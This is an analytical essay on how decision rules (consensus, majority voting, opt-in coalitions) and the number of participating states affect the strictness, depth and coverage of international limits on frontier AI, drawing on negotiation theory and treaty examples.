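# Lowest-common-denominator outcomes in large negotiations and international limits on AI

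## The question and the terms it needs

A lowest-common-denominator outcome is an agreement no stronger than its least willing party will accept. The least willing party is the participant that wants the weakest limit. People use the phrase mostly about large negotiations where every state must go along with the final text. The secretariat of UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, repeated the complaint that consensus leads to such outcomes in a note on the commission's own procedures. It added a second complaint, that any one participant can "hold the others to ransom" where consensus is the only way to decide.

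Governments now face the same problem with AI. They have begun to discuss international limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of these discussions, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, are open to every country. Joris de Mooij's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that the inclusiveness that gives any such process legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder.

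AI is unusual, though, because very few countries, mainly the United States and China, are developer states, meaning that companies build frontier AI under their jurisdiction. Almost every other country, rich or poor, is a state without frontier developers. It uses frontier AI, or lives with the consequences, but does not host its development. Suppose a hundred such states join a negotiation that runs by consensus. Each would have a veto, and more vetoes should mean a weaker limit. But these states would be restraining an industry they do not have, and if they want stricter limits than the developer states do, their joining should tighten the limit.

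Whether a wider negotiation loosens or tightens an AI limit depends on what "loosen" means and on how the negotiators reach a decision.

### What a limit on AI can be

Campaigners often speak of "red lines". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, divides them into bans on uses and bans on behaviours. A ban on a use forbids the people who deploy or operate a system from using it for, say, mass surveillance in public spaces or impersonating someone, even if the system can do these things. A ban on a behaviour requires designers to build the system so that, for example, it refuses to help anyone with a biological weapon or never copies itself without human approval.

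A limit can also be a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in an AI system at which a duty begins, such as a duty to test the system, report it to a government or stop work on it. According to the same essay, 27 countries and the European Union committed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to identifying risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation. The commitment did not itself set any thresholds.

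Strictness is where a limit is set. Suppose governments must make a developer stop training a model once its hacking ability reaches a threshold. A looser threshold might be the ability to break into a large, well-defended company network without human help. A stricter threshold would apply at a lower level of capability, such as the ability to break into a small office network that nobody is defending.

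A limit is also stricter if it requires more once the threshold is crossed. Negotiators could keep the hacking threshold where it is and replace a duty to report with a duty to stop. Some pairs of texts therefore have no obvious ranking. A low threshold that triggers only a report may be stricter or looser than a high threshold that triggers a halt, depending on what one fears. Negotiators can also accept a weaker duty in exchange for a lower threshold, or the reverse.

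The effect of a ban also depends on who bears the burden of proof. The red-lines essay proposes that developers show in advance that their systems will stay within the line, and argues that they probably could not do so for many current large language models. If that is right, requiring this proof could turn a ban on a single behaviour into something close to a ban on the systems themselves.

Vague wording makes it even harder to tell how strict a limit is. The essay contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", where it is unclear whether a persuasive answer to a user would count. Governments that disagree about how strict the limit should be can therefore sign the same ban on "power-seeking", with some reading it narrowly and others broadly.

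### Breadth, strictness, depth and coverage

ODI, a London think tank, names breadth and depth as the two main choices negotiators make about the type of agreement they want. Breadth is the number of states that take part in a negotiation or agreement. Depth is harder to define, and people often confuse it with strictness.

Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. The definition comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), a study of why states keep most of their treaties. The researchers would ideally measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures, but that benefit is hard to identify, so they use the departure from what would have happened anyway. For a treaty on tariffs or pollution, that means estimating the level that would have prevailed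 without it, either from the level at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude. Estimates for AI would be cruder because the position at signing goes out of date so fast. A cap that no developer will reach for two years has no depth when governments sign it, but may have a great deal later.

Downs and colleagues use a story about school orchestras to explain why depth matters. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by three quarters, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have picked easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to make, so a perfect record of compliance may only mean that the treaty required very little.

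Bernauer et al. tested the supposed trade-off between depth and participation on a large set of agreements, and they argue for treating depth as having several dimensions rather than as one quantity. That seems sensible for AI, where a treaty might forbid a lot but provide no way of checking compliance.

Coverage is the share of an activity that falls under the jurisdiction of states bound by a limit on it. How much coverage each state adds depends heavily on the activity. People can use AI to impersonate others in any country with an internet connection, so a ban on impersonation gains some coverage with almost every state that joins. Frontier training takes place in very few countries, so a limit on it gains nearly all its coverage when those few join.

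Strictness is a property of the text, depth can differ from party to party, and coverage depends on both the text and the list of parties. Some awkward cases show why these distinctions are useful.

When a state with no frontier developer signs a strict cap on frontier training, the limit has little depth for that state, because it was not going to train a frontier model anyway. The depth is greater if the state had been planning to host a foreign company's data centre, or if the treaty also obliges it to block shipments of chips. Without such plans or obligations, its signature may still be useful, for instance in putting pressure on other states, but it is not evidence that the state has given anything up.

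If 150 such states signed the cap while the United States and China stayed out, the text would be as strict as before and the breadth would be impressive, but the coverage would be close to zero. Anyone who judged the treaty by its wording and number of signatures would mistake it for a great success.

A loose limit can also be deep. If the United States and China alone agreed to tell each other about their largest training runs, the limit would be loose and have a breadth of two. It would still cover most of the activity in question, and it could be fairly deep if neither government would otherwise have told the other anything.

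Real texts can be harder to classify. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the New Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit in February 2026. (Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.) The declaration has breadth and includes the developer states, but it is a non-binding statement of principles. It binds no state to a limit, so its coverage, in the sense used here, is nil.

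### Decision rules and where they apply

A simple majority means more votes for than against. A qualified majority requires a larger share of the votes, most often two thirds. UNCITRAL distinguishes "unanimity" from "consensus", though people tend to use the words interchangeably. Unanimity is the result of a vote in which nobody votes against, though some may abstain. Consensus is adoption without a vote and without a formal objection from any participant.

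Consensus therefore does not require every delegation to agree with a text. A delegation can put its reservations on the record and let the text through. In UNCITRAL in 1987, France did not oppose the consensus on a draft convention on bills of exchange, but it stated that the draft had shortcomings that would discourage states from joining.

Consensus in effect gives every participant a veto, but only if no one calls a vote. UN lawyers have repeatedly advised that any member may insist on a vote, except in the rare bodies whose rules allow only consensus. Where voting is allowed, an objector can therefore be outvoted, though a habit of not voting can preserve the veto in practice. UNCITRAL has had the power to vote since its first session in 1968, but by 2007 it had held only one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna. When it could not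 agree on parts of a draft convention, it put the disputed provisions in square brackets and left them to a later conference.

The value of a veto depends on the default outcome (the "reversion point" in the literature), which is what holds if the parties reach no agreement. For frontier AI, the default is whatever national laws and company policies require. A government that is content with this default loses little by blocking a draft agreement, while one that fears it has to weigh a weak agreement against none.

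The main forums make decisions differently. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, each member has one vote. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, and important ones, including recommendations on international peace and security, need two thirds. Only votes for and against count. If 90 states voted for a resolution on dangerous AI, 40 voted against and 60 abstained, it would pass even under the two-thirds rule, with the support of fewer than half of the 193 members. The Assembly can decide by simple majority to add categories of questions that need two thirds, but it cannot require a different majority, such as three quarters. United Nations lawyers advised in a 1977 memorandum that it may not depart from the majorities that the UN Charter specifies. No developer state can veto a text in the Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend limits to states, not impose them.

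UN weapons talks run by consensus. The main ones on AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that governments consider inhumane or indiscriminate. The treaty's parties have an expert group on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The group's mandate, restated in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), requires the group to adopt its report by consensus.

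The legal basis for this practice is weak. According to Elvira Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, states adopted the original convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and this set the precedent. In 1995 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that the precedent was not a rule and that the conference could choose another procedure, but states have kept the practice.

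Under the consensus rule, any party can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers stopped the 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations in November 2026, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) quotes the parties' decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead, which means each party keeps its veto in the next round. In the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 161 states had earlier supported a resolution urging the expert group to finish its work, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

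Governments choose whether to sign the declarations produced at AI summits. Those that sign form an opt-in coalition, a group of willing states that adopts a text binding or addressing only its signatories. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Their refusal did not stop the others from adopting it. Still, a host that badly wants a particular government's signature has a reason to write a text that government can sign, so a declaration can end up weak even when no one holds a veto. A government that refuses to sign did not necessarily want a weaker text. One of the British government's stated objections was that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance.

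### The loosening argument and the tightening argument

The loosening argument starts from the veto that consensus gives every party. A text can be no stricter than the least willing party will accept, which political scientists call the law of the least ambitious program, and each new participant may be less willing than all the others. In the usual form of the argument, which Gilligan (2004) sets out for treaties in general, admitting states that are not committed to cooperation gives a treaty more members, but each member does less than the committed states could have done on their own.

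The tightening argument starts from the fact that most states that could join a limit on frontier AI have no frontier developers. They would share in the protection while giving up little of the profit or power that comes from building the most capable systems. If they therefore want lower thresholds and heavier duties than the developer states do, each one that joins will vote and argue for a stricter limit.

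## How the decision rule turns preferences into a limit

The loosening argument applies to negotiations run by consensus, while the tightening argument works best where states vote. The same governments with the same preferences can end up with very different limits under the two rules. Researchers have studied this for fisheries, farm subsidies and trade, and much of what they found can be applied to AI with only some arithmetic.

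### Underdal's law and two theories that resemble it

The political scientist Arild Underdal published the law of the least ambitious program in 1980, in a book on fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. The law covers regulations that need the agreement of every significant party and that the parties judge purely on their merits, with no other issues under negotiation. Underdal concluded that in such cases states adopt only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

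Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), trace the law to three premises. A decision needs the consent of every state to which it would apply, governments choose their positions by comparing the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own payoff. Such a government rejects any proposal that would leave it worse off, however much the others would gain, and its rejection alone blocks the proposal. The states can therefore adopt only what the most reluctant government will accept.

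Underdal allowed for exceptions, since arguments, side payments and political pressure can move a reluctant state. In 1998 he narrowed the veto to "pivotal" parties, meaning those the others cannot do without. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it. For a limit on frontier training, though, the United States and China clearly are pivotal, since without them the limit would cover almost no such training. A small state with no developers is pivotal only if the forum's rules make it so.

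People often conflate Underdal's law with the "joint-decision trap". *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf 1988) used this concept to explain why the European Community kept an agricultural policy that almost everyone considered a failure. Guaranteed prices led farmers to produce huge surpluses. Consumers paid for these through high food prices, then paid again as taxpayers to store and dispose of them, while small farmers still did not earn an acceptable income. Scharpf blamed two features of the Community: its decisions depended directly on the agreement of member governments, and that agreement had to be unanimous or nearly unanimous.

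The trap differs from Underdal's law in what happens when talks fail. Underdal's states start with no common rule, so each does as it likes. Scharpf's states already live under a common rule and cannot easily leave, so the old rule continues, and a single government that likes it can block any change. Unanimity protected the farm policy in this way, even though the policy was fairly ambitious.

Veto-player theory is more general. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The veto players for American legislation are the House, the Senate and the president. In a negotiation by consensus, every participant is a veto player. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they would all accept. The theory is about how hard it is to change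 the status quo in either direction, and does not imply that the least ambitious proposal wins.

For frontier AI, the three theories currently predict the same outcome, because the status quo, with no binding international limit on training, is also the loosest option. Their predictions would differ once a strict limit was in force.

### A model on one line

Let strictness run from 0 to 100, where 0 means no international limit and is also the default outcome. Each state has an ideal limit on this scale and prefers outcomes nearer to it.

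A state whose ideal is 10 ends up 10 points from what it wants if the talks fail. A text at 20 is also 10 points away, so the state will accept anything up to 20. In general, a state with ideal *a* accepts a text *x* if

|*x* − *a*| ≤ *a*, which means that *x* lies between 0 and 2*a*.

Under consensus, every state must accept the text, so it cannot be stricter than twice the lowest ideal. It should not be looser than the lowest ideal, because then every state would prefer something stricter. Where it falls in this range depends on who controls the text. If the least willing party does, it sets the limit at its own ideal. If a stricter state can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can raise the limit to as high as twice the lowest ideal.

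Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, introduced this kind of offer to explain votes on public spending. Voters who can only accept or reject a proposed budget will accept one well above their ideal if rejecting it would leave them with a budget even further from that ideal.

The factor of two depends on the assumption that governments dislike a limit that is too strict exactly as much as one that is too loose by the same amount. A government that worried more about losing a technological race than about an accident would refuse well before a limit reached twice its ideal strictness. The ceiling would then be lower, but the least willing party would still set it.

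If states instead decide by simple majority vote and anyone can propose amendments, the limit moves to the median ideal, the one in the middle when all the ideals are ranked. A majority would reject any move up or down from there.

### Why the number of states matters

Suppose each state's ideal is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each ideal independent of the others. The ideals of N states divide the line into N + 1 gaps, which have the same length on average, so the expected value of the lowest ideal is 1/(N + 1). This is about 0.17 for 5 states, 0.05 for 20, and 0.005 for the 193 members of the UN. The median stays near 0.5.

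Most newcomers don't change the lowest ideal. When a twenty-first state joins twenty others, it has only a 1 in 21 chance of wanting a looser limit than all of them. But once a state has lowered the lowest ideal, later newcomers can't raise it, and a negotiation open to the whole world creates many chances for it to fall.

Real preferences are not random draws. If states oppose AI limits mainly because they have a frontier industry to protect, then states without one should rarely want the loosest limit. But inviting many of them is still risky. Suppose five developer states invite the other 188 members of the UN, and each newcomer has a 99% chance of wanting a limit at least as strict as the loosest one preferred by any of the five. The chance that at least one newcomer wants something looser is about 85%. A government might want this because it has promised its support to a developer state,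 is courting a data-centre investor, or objects to international inspections of any kind.

### Adding states to a negotiation

This invented example starts with five developer states, whose ideals are 10, 30, 40, 50 and 60. It then adds ten states without frontier developers, whose ideals are 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 80, 80 and 85, and finally one more state with an ideal of 5. The figures show how differently the rules respond. Except in the second row, the table assumes that the limit starts at 0 and rises one point at a time as long as the required number of states want it to.

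| Decision rule | Five developer states | With ten stricter states | With one more state at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Consensus, strictest text that all would accept | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| All but one | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Two-thirds majority | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| Simple majority | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The ten newcomers all want a limit of at least 50. Adding them raises the limit under simple majority from 40 to 60 but does not change it under consensus. Adding the state that wants a limit of 5 then halves the consensus limit without affecting the majority limit. A rule that ignores a single objector does much better than consensus as long as there is only one objector.

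Under consensus, the ten newcomers are what Tsebelis calls "absorbed". A new veto player is absorbed when its ideal lies within the range of the existing players' ideals, because it never blocks a change that all of them want. For example, a French president from the same side as the parliamentary majority makes no difference as a veto player. But when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and it had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

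In the AI example, even a newcomer that wants a stricter limit than everyone else does not change the ceiling. It would accept any text that the least willing party accepts, since the alternative is no limit.

So when a deal requires consensus and the default is no limit, a newcomer can lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged. It can raise the ceiling only by changing what the least willing party wants or by offering that party something in exchange. If the newcomer took over the drafting, it might still tighten the text below the ceiling, in this case from 10 towards 20.

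A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a government that loses a majority vote can stay out. Suppose each state signs only if the limit is no stricter than its ideal, and the fifteen states open a text at 60 for signature. Nine would sign, but only one of them is a developer state. A text at 30 would bind four of the five developer states, and a text at 10 would bind all five.

Multiplying each text's strictness by the number of developer states it binds gives the texts at 30 and 40 the highest score, 120 each. The majority's text at 60 scores 60, and the consensus text at 10 scores 50. This measure is crude, and it greatly overstates the value of partial coverage if a single unrestrained developer could cause the disaster the limit is meant to prevent.

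In a consensus negotiation, a state whose ideal limit is 30 would accept anything up to 60, because its refusal would leave everyone without a limit. The same state would refuse to sign an opt-in text at 35, because the others may go ahead without it, and it would then benefit from their restraint without accepting any itself.

In *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, Harstad (2024) works through a standard model of this temptation. Each country benefits from the total that all countries contribute, the cost of contributing rises steeply, and the members of a coalition contribute whatever is best for them as a group. In suitable units, a country that leaves a coalition of four saves 7.5 in costs and loses 6 in benefits, so it is better off leaving. The benefits fall because the country and the three remaining members all contribute less. In a coalition of three, the saving and the loss are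 both 4, so a country has no reason to leave.

Coalitions in this model therefore never have more than three members. Harstad points out that many real coalitions are much larger and that different assumptions about costs give different sizes. For frontier AI, a coalition of three might be enough if it had the right members.

### How often states really decide by consensus

Underdal's law applies only when everyone has a veto, and Hovi and Sprinz object that many international bodies decide by vote instead. The International Whaling Commission can amend its main regulations with three quarters of the votes. Two thirds of the parties to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, can add a species to its lists.

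They also reproduce figures from a database of environmental agreements compiled by other researchers. Of the decision rules in the database, 47% call for unanimity or consensus and 22% for qualified majority. In practice, states use unanimity or consensus in 79% of cases and qualified majority in only 8%. States often give themselves the right to vote and then do not use it, so on balance the figures support Underdal, though they also show that the law is not universal.

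Switching from unanimity to majority voting can change a lot. In the late 1980s, the European Community was negotiating under unanimity over whether to require catalytic converters in cars, and the talks stalled over small cars. An ambitious standard became possible once governments could decide by majority, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors helped. Tsebelis makes a similar point about the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987 and brought qualified majority voting into regular use. Within five years the Community had passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed its single market.

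The order of votes can matter too, even when everyone has a veto. Suppose the five developer states vote on two texts, one at 18 and one at 10, and all of them prefer either text to no limit. If the text at 18 comes up first, the state whose ideal is 10 can veto it, knowing that the others will then settle for 10. If the text at 10 comes up first, the state whose ideal is 60 can veto it, knowing that the state whose ideal is 10 will then accept 18 rather than have no limit.

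Hovi and Sprinz use an example like this to show that unanimity does not guarantee that the least ambitious program will be adopted. This objection is weaker than their others because it holds only if the second vote is the last, and diplomats who dislike the likely result of a vote can usually arrange another meeting.

### Vetoes that states cannot afford to use

Consensus gives every state the same formal right to block a decision, but not all states have the power to use it. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) examines how consensus worked in the World Trade Organization (WTO) and in the arrangement it replaced in 1995, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). States launched rounds of trade talks by bargaining as formal equals. They bargained on the basis of power when they closed the rounds and produced binding law. The United States and the European Community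 dominated the agenda, and the results were lopsided.

Steinberg argues that powerful members kept the consensus rule anyway, partly because they learned in meetings of equals what other members would accept, which helped them set the agenda. He calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy". *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that consensus does not give members equal influence, because some are better able to maintain a veto than others.

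Powerful states can also change what a veto would achieve. When the WTO replaced the GATT, developing countries could no longer avoid the WTO's broader obligations by staying under the old rules. They could still refuse to join, but refusing no longer preserved what they had. In the model, this moves the default further from a state's ideal, so the state accepts texts it would once have blocked.

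The trade evidence weakens one part of the loosening argument. If the United States and China agreed on a limit at 20, a small state with an ideal of 5 might well object, but it would probably not hold out for long against the countries that supply its chips and AI models. The same evidence suggests that many small states would struggle to use consensus to force a strict limit on the developer states, because the developer states would have more power in that dispute too.

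Control of the text matters even more where states vote. Among the fifteen states in the example, a government with an ideal of 85 could offer a take-it-or-leave-it text at 85 and win twelve votes, since only the states at 10, 30 and 40 would prefer no limit. A government with an ideal of 10 could offer a text at 10 and win all fifteen. If nobody else may propose amendments, the drafter can move the result anywhere from 10 to 85 under majority rule, compared with only 10 to 20 under consensus.

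### Paying and persuading the least willing party

Underdal's law assumes that states consider a limit on its own. In practice they can offer money, technology or concessions on some other issue.

Suppose one point on the scale is worth the same amount, one unit, to every state. Among the five developer states, the median limit, 40, gives the largest total benefit. At that limit, the state with an ideal of 10 is 20 units worse off than with no limit, while the other four together are 140 units better off. If those four pay it 20 units or a little more, all five will agree to 40.

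When the ten stricter states join the talks, the limit with the largest total benefit is 60. The least willing party would now need a payment of 40 units to accept it, and the others together would gain 690. Strict newcomers therefore cannot outvote the least willing party under consensus, but they can tighten a limit by helping to pay for that party's consent.

This result depends on the assumption that a point is worth the same to everyone. If a point were worth more than about 17 times as much to the least willing party as to each of the others, their gains would be too small to compensate it for accepting 60. A government that expected frontier AI to decide its economic and military future might put the ratio far higher.

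Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, examine such payments in a committee that votes on a reform. Members can promise each other transfers that depend on the outcome of the vote. Those who gain most make promises to those who gain least, and this leads to efficient decisions. The model assumes that members can coordinate their promises and will keep them, both of which would be hard for governments.

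A payment can also go to a party other than the least willing one. In the 1980s the British government was the main opponent of a European directive on pollution from large power plants and other combustion plants, and the directive needed unanimous approval. According to Hovi and Sprinz, the other governments compensated Britain's allies, which left Britain isolated. Britain could still veto the directive but did not want to be the only country doing so, and it eventually gave in.

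Payments have the drawback of rewarding reluctance. Harstad notes that the prospect of a transfer can lead countries to bargain harder, or to send representatives who are less keen on cooperation than the country itself. In the model, a state with an ideal of 10 would gain by pretending its ideal was 5.

The strict states give up less when persuasion works. If they convinced the least willing party that AI was more dangerous than it had thought, and its ideal rose from 10 to 25, the consensus limit would rise with it and the ceiling would go from 20 to 50. Convincing any other state would raise the limit only if that state then influenced the least willing party.

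Scharpf thought that success under unanimity depended heavily on the style of negotiation. He distinguished "problem solving", where participants appeal to common values, from "bargaining", where they appeal to each other's self-interest and offer incentives, and "confrontation", which relies on power. Confrontation is a poor strategy for anyone who wants change under unanimity, because the people they pressure can still say no. It suits those who want to keep the status quo or to demand a lot in return for giving it up.

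### Why unanimity invites hold-outs

The argument so far implies that, under consensus, newcomers who want a strict limit at worst make no difference. A bargaining model in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this.

In the model, a group has to divide a fixed benefit, and each round of talks has two stages. First, each player may publicly commit to rejecting any deal that gives it less than a certain share. Each commitment holds with some probability and otherwise collapses. For example, a president might tell voters that the country will never accept less than half, and later find an excuse to back down. Second, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, and the others accept or reject it. If too few accept, everyone waits for the next round, and the delay leaves them worse off.

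Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which every player makes an extreme demand and hopes that all the other players' commitments will collapse. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Here, a player that softened its demand would still be blocked by the other players' demands, and would give up the chance of a very good deal. The players reach agreement only in a round where at most one commitment holds.

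If commitments hold half the time, three players agree in half of all rounds, five players agree in fewer than one in five, and twenty players agree in about one in 50,000.

Better equilibria sometimes exist, in which players make compatible demands and agree at once. But for n players this requires commitments to hold with a probability of at least

((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

This is 63% for three players, 92% for ten and 99.6% for 193. It rises with the number of players because a player who asks for a little more is gambling that someone else's commitment will collapse, and in a large group at least one usually does.

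In the model, the problem disappears under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires every vote but one. A proposer can then leave out whichever player is demanding the most. Nobody wants to be left out, so the players undercut each other's demands until nobody commits to an excessive one, and they agree immediately.

Miettinen and Vanberg compare the tactic to the Turkish president's public objections to Finland and Sweden joining NATO, which experts interpreted as an attempt to win concessions from the United States and other members. The same tactic could easily appear in AI talks. A state without frontier developers might want a very strict limit and still threaten to block it to get chips, computing power or a seat on the inspection body. Under consensus, then, newcomers can do harm even if none of them wants a looser text, because the default remains in place while they hold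 up the agreement.

The model concerns the division of a fixed benefit, so it can explain why an agreement comes late but not how strict it will be. It also leaves out the harm a majority can do to those it outvotes, which Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge is the main argument for unanimity. With three players and majority rule, one player gets nothing. Harstad argues that every country may nevertheless be better off in the long run under majority rule, depending on how much countries' preferences differ and how heavily a majority can tax the minority.

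### When a strict limit already exists

The outcome is different if the default is a strict limit. Suppose the five developer states have inherited a limit of 70 that stays in force until they agree to change it. All five consider this too strict, and under consensus they will loosen it to somewhere between 50 and 60. If the ten stricter states join before the talks begin, the state with an ideal of 85 will veto any loosening, the state with an ideal of 10 will veto any tightening, and the limit will stay at 70.

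With these fifteen states, consensus would preserve any existing limit between 10 and 85. If changes needed a two-thirds majority instead, any existing limit between 55 and 70 would survive. Strict newcomers can therefore keep an existing strict limit in place, even if they could not have created it by consensus.

Governments have already used voting rules that make a measure hard to adopt and also hard to remove. In 1990 any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed sanctions on Iraq. Once the sanctions were in place, Hovi and Sprinz point out, lifting them required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them going. CITES has a milder version of this rule. Banning trade in a species takes two thirds of the votes, and so does removing the ban, so just over a third can preserve it.

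At a conference on the European Union's treaties in 1996 and 1997, the British government proposed limiting the powers of the European Court of Justice, with support from several other governments. The proposal was less ambitious than leaving the treaties alone, so by Underdal's law it should have done well, but it failed because it needed every government's agreement.

Trade disputes show how much changing only the default can matter under a consensus rule. According to Steinberg's *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* (2004), a GATT panel's ruling gained full legal force only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing country could block it. The WTO adopts a ruling automatically unless its members reject it by consensus, so the winning country can block the rejection.

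Negotiators of an AI treaty could make the same choice about renewal. If a capability threshold expired after two years unless all parties renewed it, the least willing party could veto it every two years. If the threshold continued until all parties agreed to relax it, the state that most wanted to keep it would hold the veto. Governments would foresee this, and a reluctant one might refuse to sign a limit that it could not loosen alone.

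The protection also lasts only as long as states stay in the treaty. Scharpf's trap requires that members cannot easily leave, and Hovi and Sprinz note that a state may lose much less by leaving an environmental treaty than by leaving the EU. A developer state with the right to withdraw from an AI treaty on six months' notice could escape a limit of 70 without anyone's consent.

A limit that nobody can change may also become outdated. European governments were slow to fix their farm policy even after its faults were obvious. Scharpf describes how they finally made some changes in 1984, when the Community was running out of money. Raising its revenue also required unanimity, so Britain and West Germany, which paid in more than they received, could demand savings in return. For AI, a threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover fewer dangerous systems as developers learned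 to build them with less. Tightening it would again require every state's consent, including that of the state that had wanted the loosest limit.

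## Whether wider agreements are shallower

If the least willing party sets the limit, agreements with many members should tend to be shallow. Political scientists have argued about this for thirty years, and the evidence, most of it from trade, is more mixed than that reasoning suggests. Much also depends on whether every member has to adopt the same limit, which an AI treaty might not require.

### Why states keep most of their treaties

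The debate grew out of a 1996 paper in which Downs and colleagues warned that states may comply with their treaties only because the treaties require little. They were responding to scholars who had concluded from states' good record of compliance that the threat of punishment hardly matters.

In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% when they do not cooperate, and a treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. Each country gains from the treaty but would gain more by cheating while the other complied. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is that the other country would raise its own tariffs again for a while. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Even if cheating ended cooperation for good, the deepest cut the two countries could sustain would be about 37%.

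The treaties that Downs and colleagues review mostly fit this pattern. SALT II, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear forces, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50–70%. To reach consensus on a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, governments removed every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, was among the most ambitious arms control agreements ever made, and its parties cheated. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. Only five powers had joined that treaty, so a small membership does not guarantee compliance.

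The agreements from the end of the Cold War are harder to fit into this pattern. START cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by 40% but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suspect that START was shallower than it looks, because the Soviet political system was disappearing and the old trend in weapons production was no longer a fair comparison.

They discuss the size of agreements only near the end. If an agreement excludes states that would often be tempted to cheat, the remaining members can set and enforce a higher standard, which might explain why deep agreements tend to have few members. They say they do not know whether states really face this trade-off between size and depth.

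### Starting small

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, published two years later by the same three researchers, models how the trade-off could arise. Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the model with eleven states, ranked from least to most by how much they want to pollute a shared body of water. Members vote on one pollution level for all of them. If all eleven join at the start and a simple majority decides, the sixth state gets its ideal level. If only the five cleanest states join, the third state gets its ideal level, which is much stricter. These founders can admit the others later, as each becomes willing to accept a low level. The original model uses a two-thirds majority, but the logic is the same.

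Under a two-thirds rule, the order in which states join can affect the limit even if no state's preferences change. Take the fifteen invented states used earlier, whose ideal limits run from 10 to 85. If all of them negotiate together, starting from no limit, they agree on 55, because no stricter limit has ten supporters. Suppose instead that the five states that want the strictest limits begin alone and agree on 75. They then admit the others one at a time, in order from strictest to loosest, and the limit in force stays until two thirds of the members vote to change it. By the time all fifteen have joined, the limit has fallen only to 70, because states that want to loosen it further need ten votes.

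In this example, the seven states keenest on limiting AI join first, but they have no frontier developers, so their strict limit would at first cover no frontier training. If the founders were instead the three keenest developer states, they would agree on 50, and that limit would remain after the other two developer states joined. All five negotiating together would have agreed on only 30.

But the last two states would have to want to join, and a state with an ideal of 10 would much rather have no limit than a limit of 50. Countries outside a trade bloc often accept its terms because they want to sell to its members. The founders of an AI agreement would need something comparable to offer, such as access to chips.

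### Gilligan's objection

Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must adopt an identical policy. Many treaties let policies differ between members. Suppose two states are keen to clean up a lake, while a third wants to keep polluting it but would prefer that its neighbours did not. Letting the keen states pollute more would not win over the third. All three can be better off if the keen states make large cuts and the third makes a small one.

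In his model, each state *i* chooses its own level of pollution, *x*ᵢ. It has an ideal level for itself, *z*ᵢ, and wants every other state to emit nothing. Its payoff is

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ², where the sum runs over all the other states.

Without an agreement, each state pollutes at its own ideal level, although they would all gain if they all cut back. A randomly chosen state then proposes a treaty, naming the states it invites and a separate pollution level for each. If they all accept, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, nothing changes and another randomly chosen state makes a proposal.

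Once a treaty is in force, the members punish anyone who pollutes more than it allows by returning to their own pre-treaty pollution levels for a set number of periods. The proposer therefore has to offer each state enough to make it sign and comply, but has no reason to offer more. Heavy polluters get easier terms because they lose less if there is no treaty.

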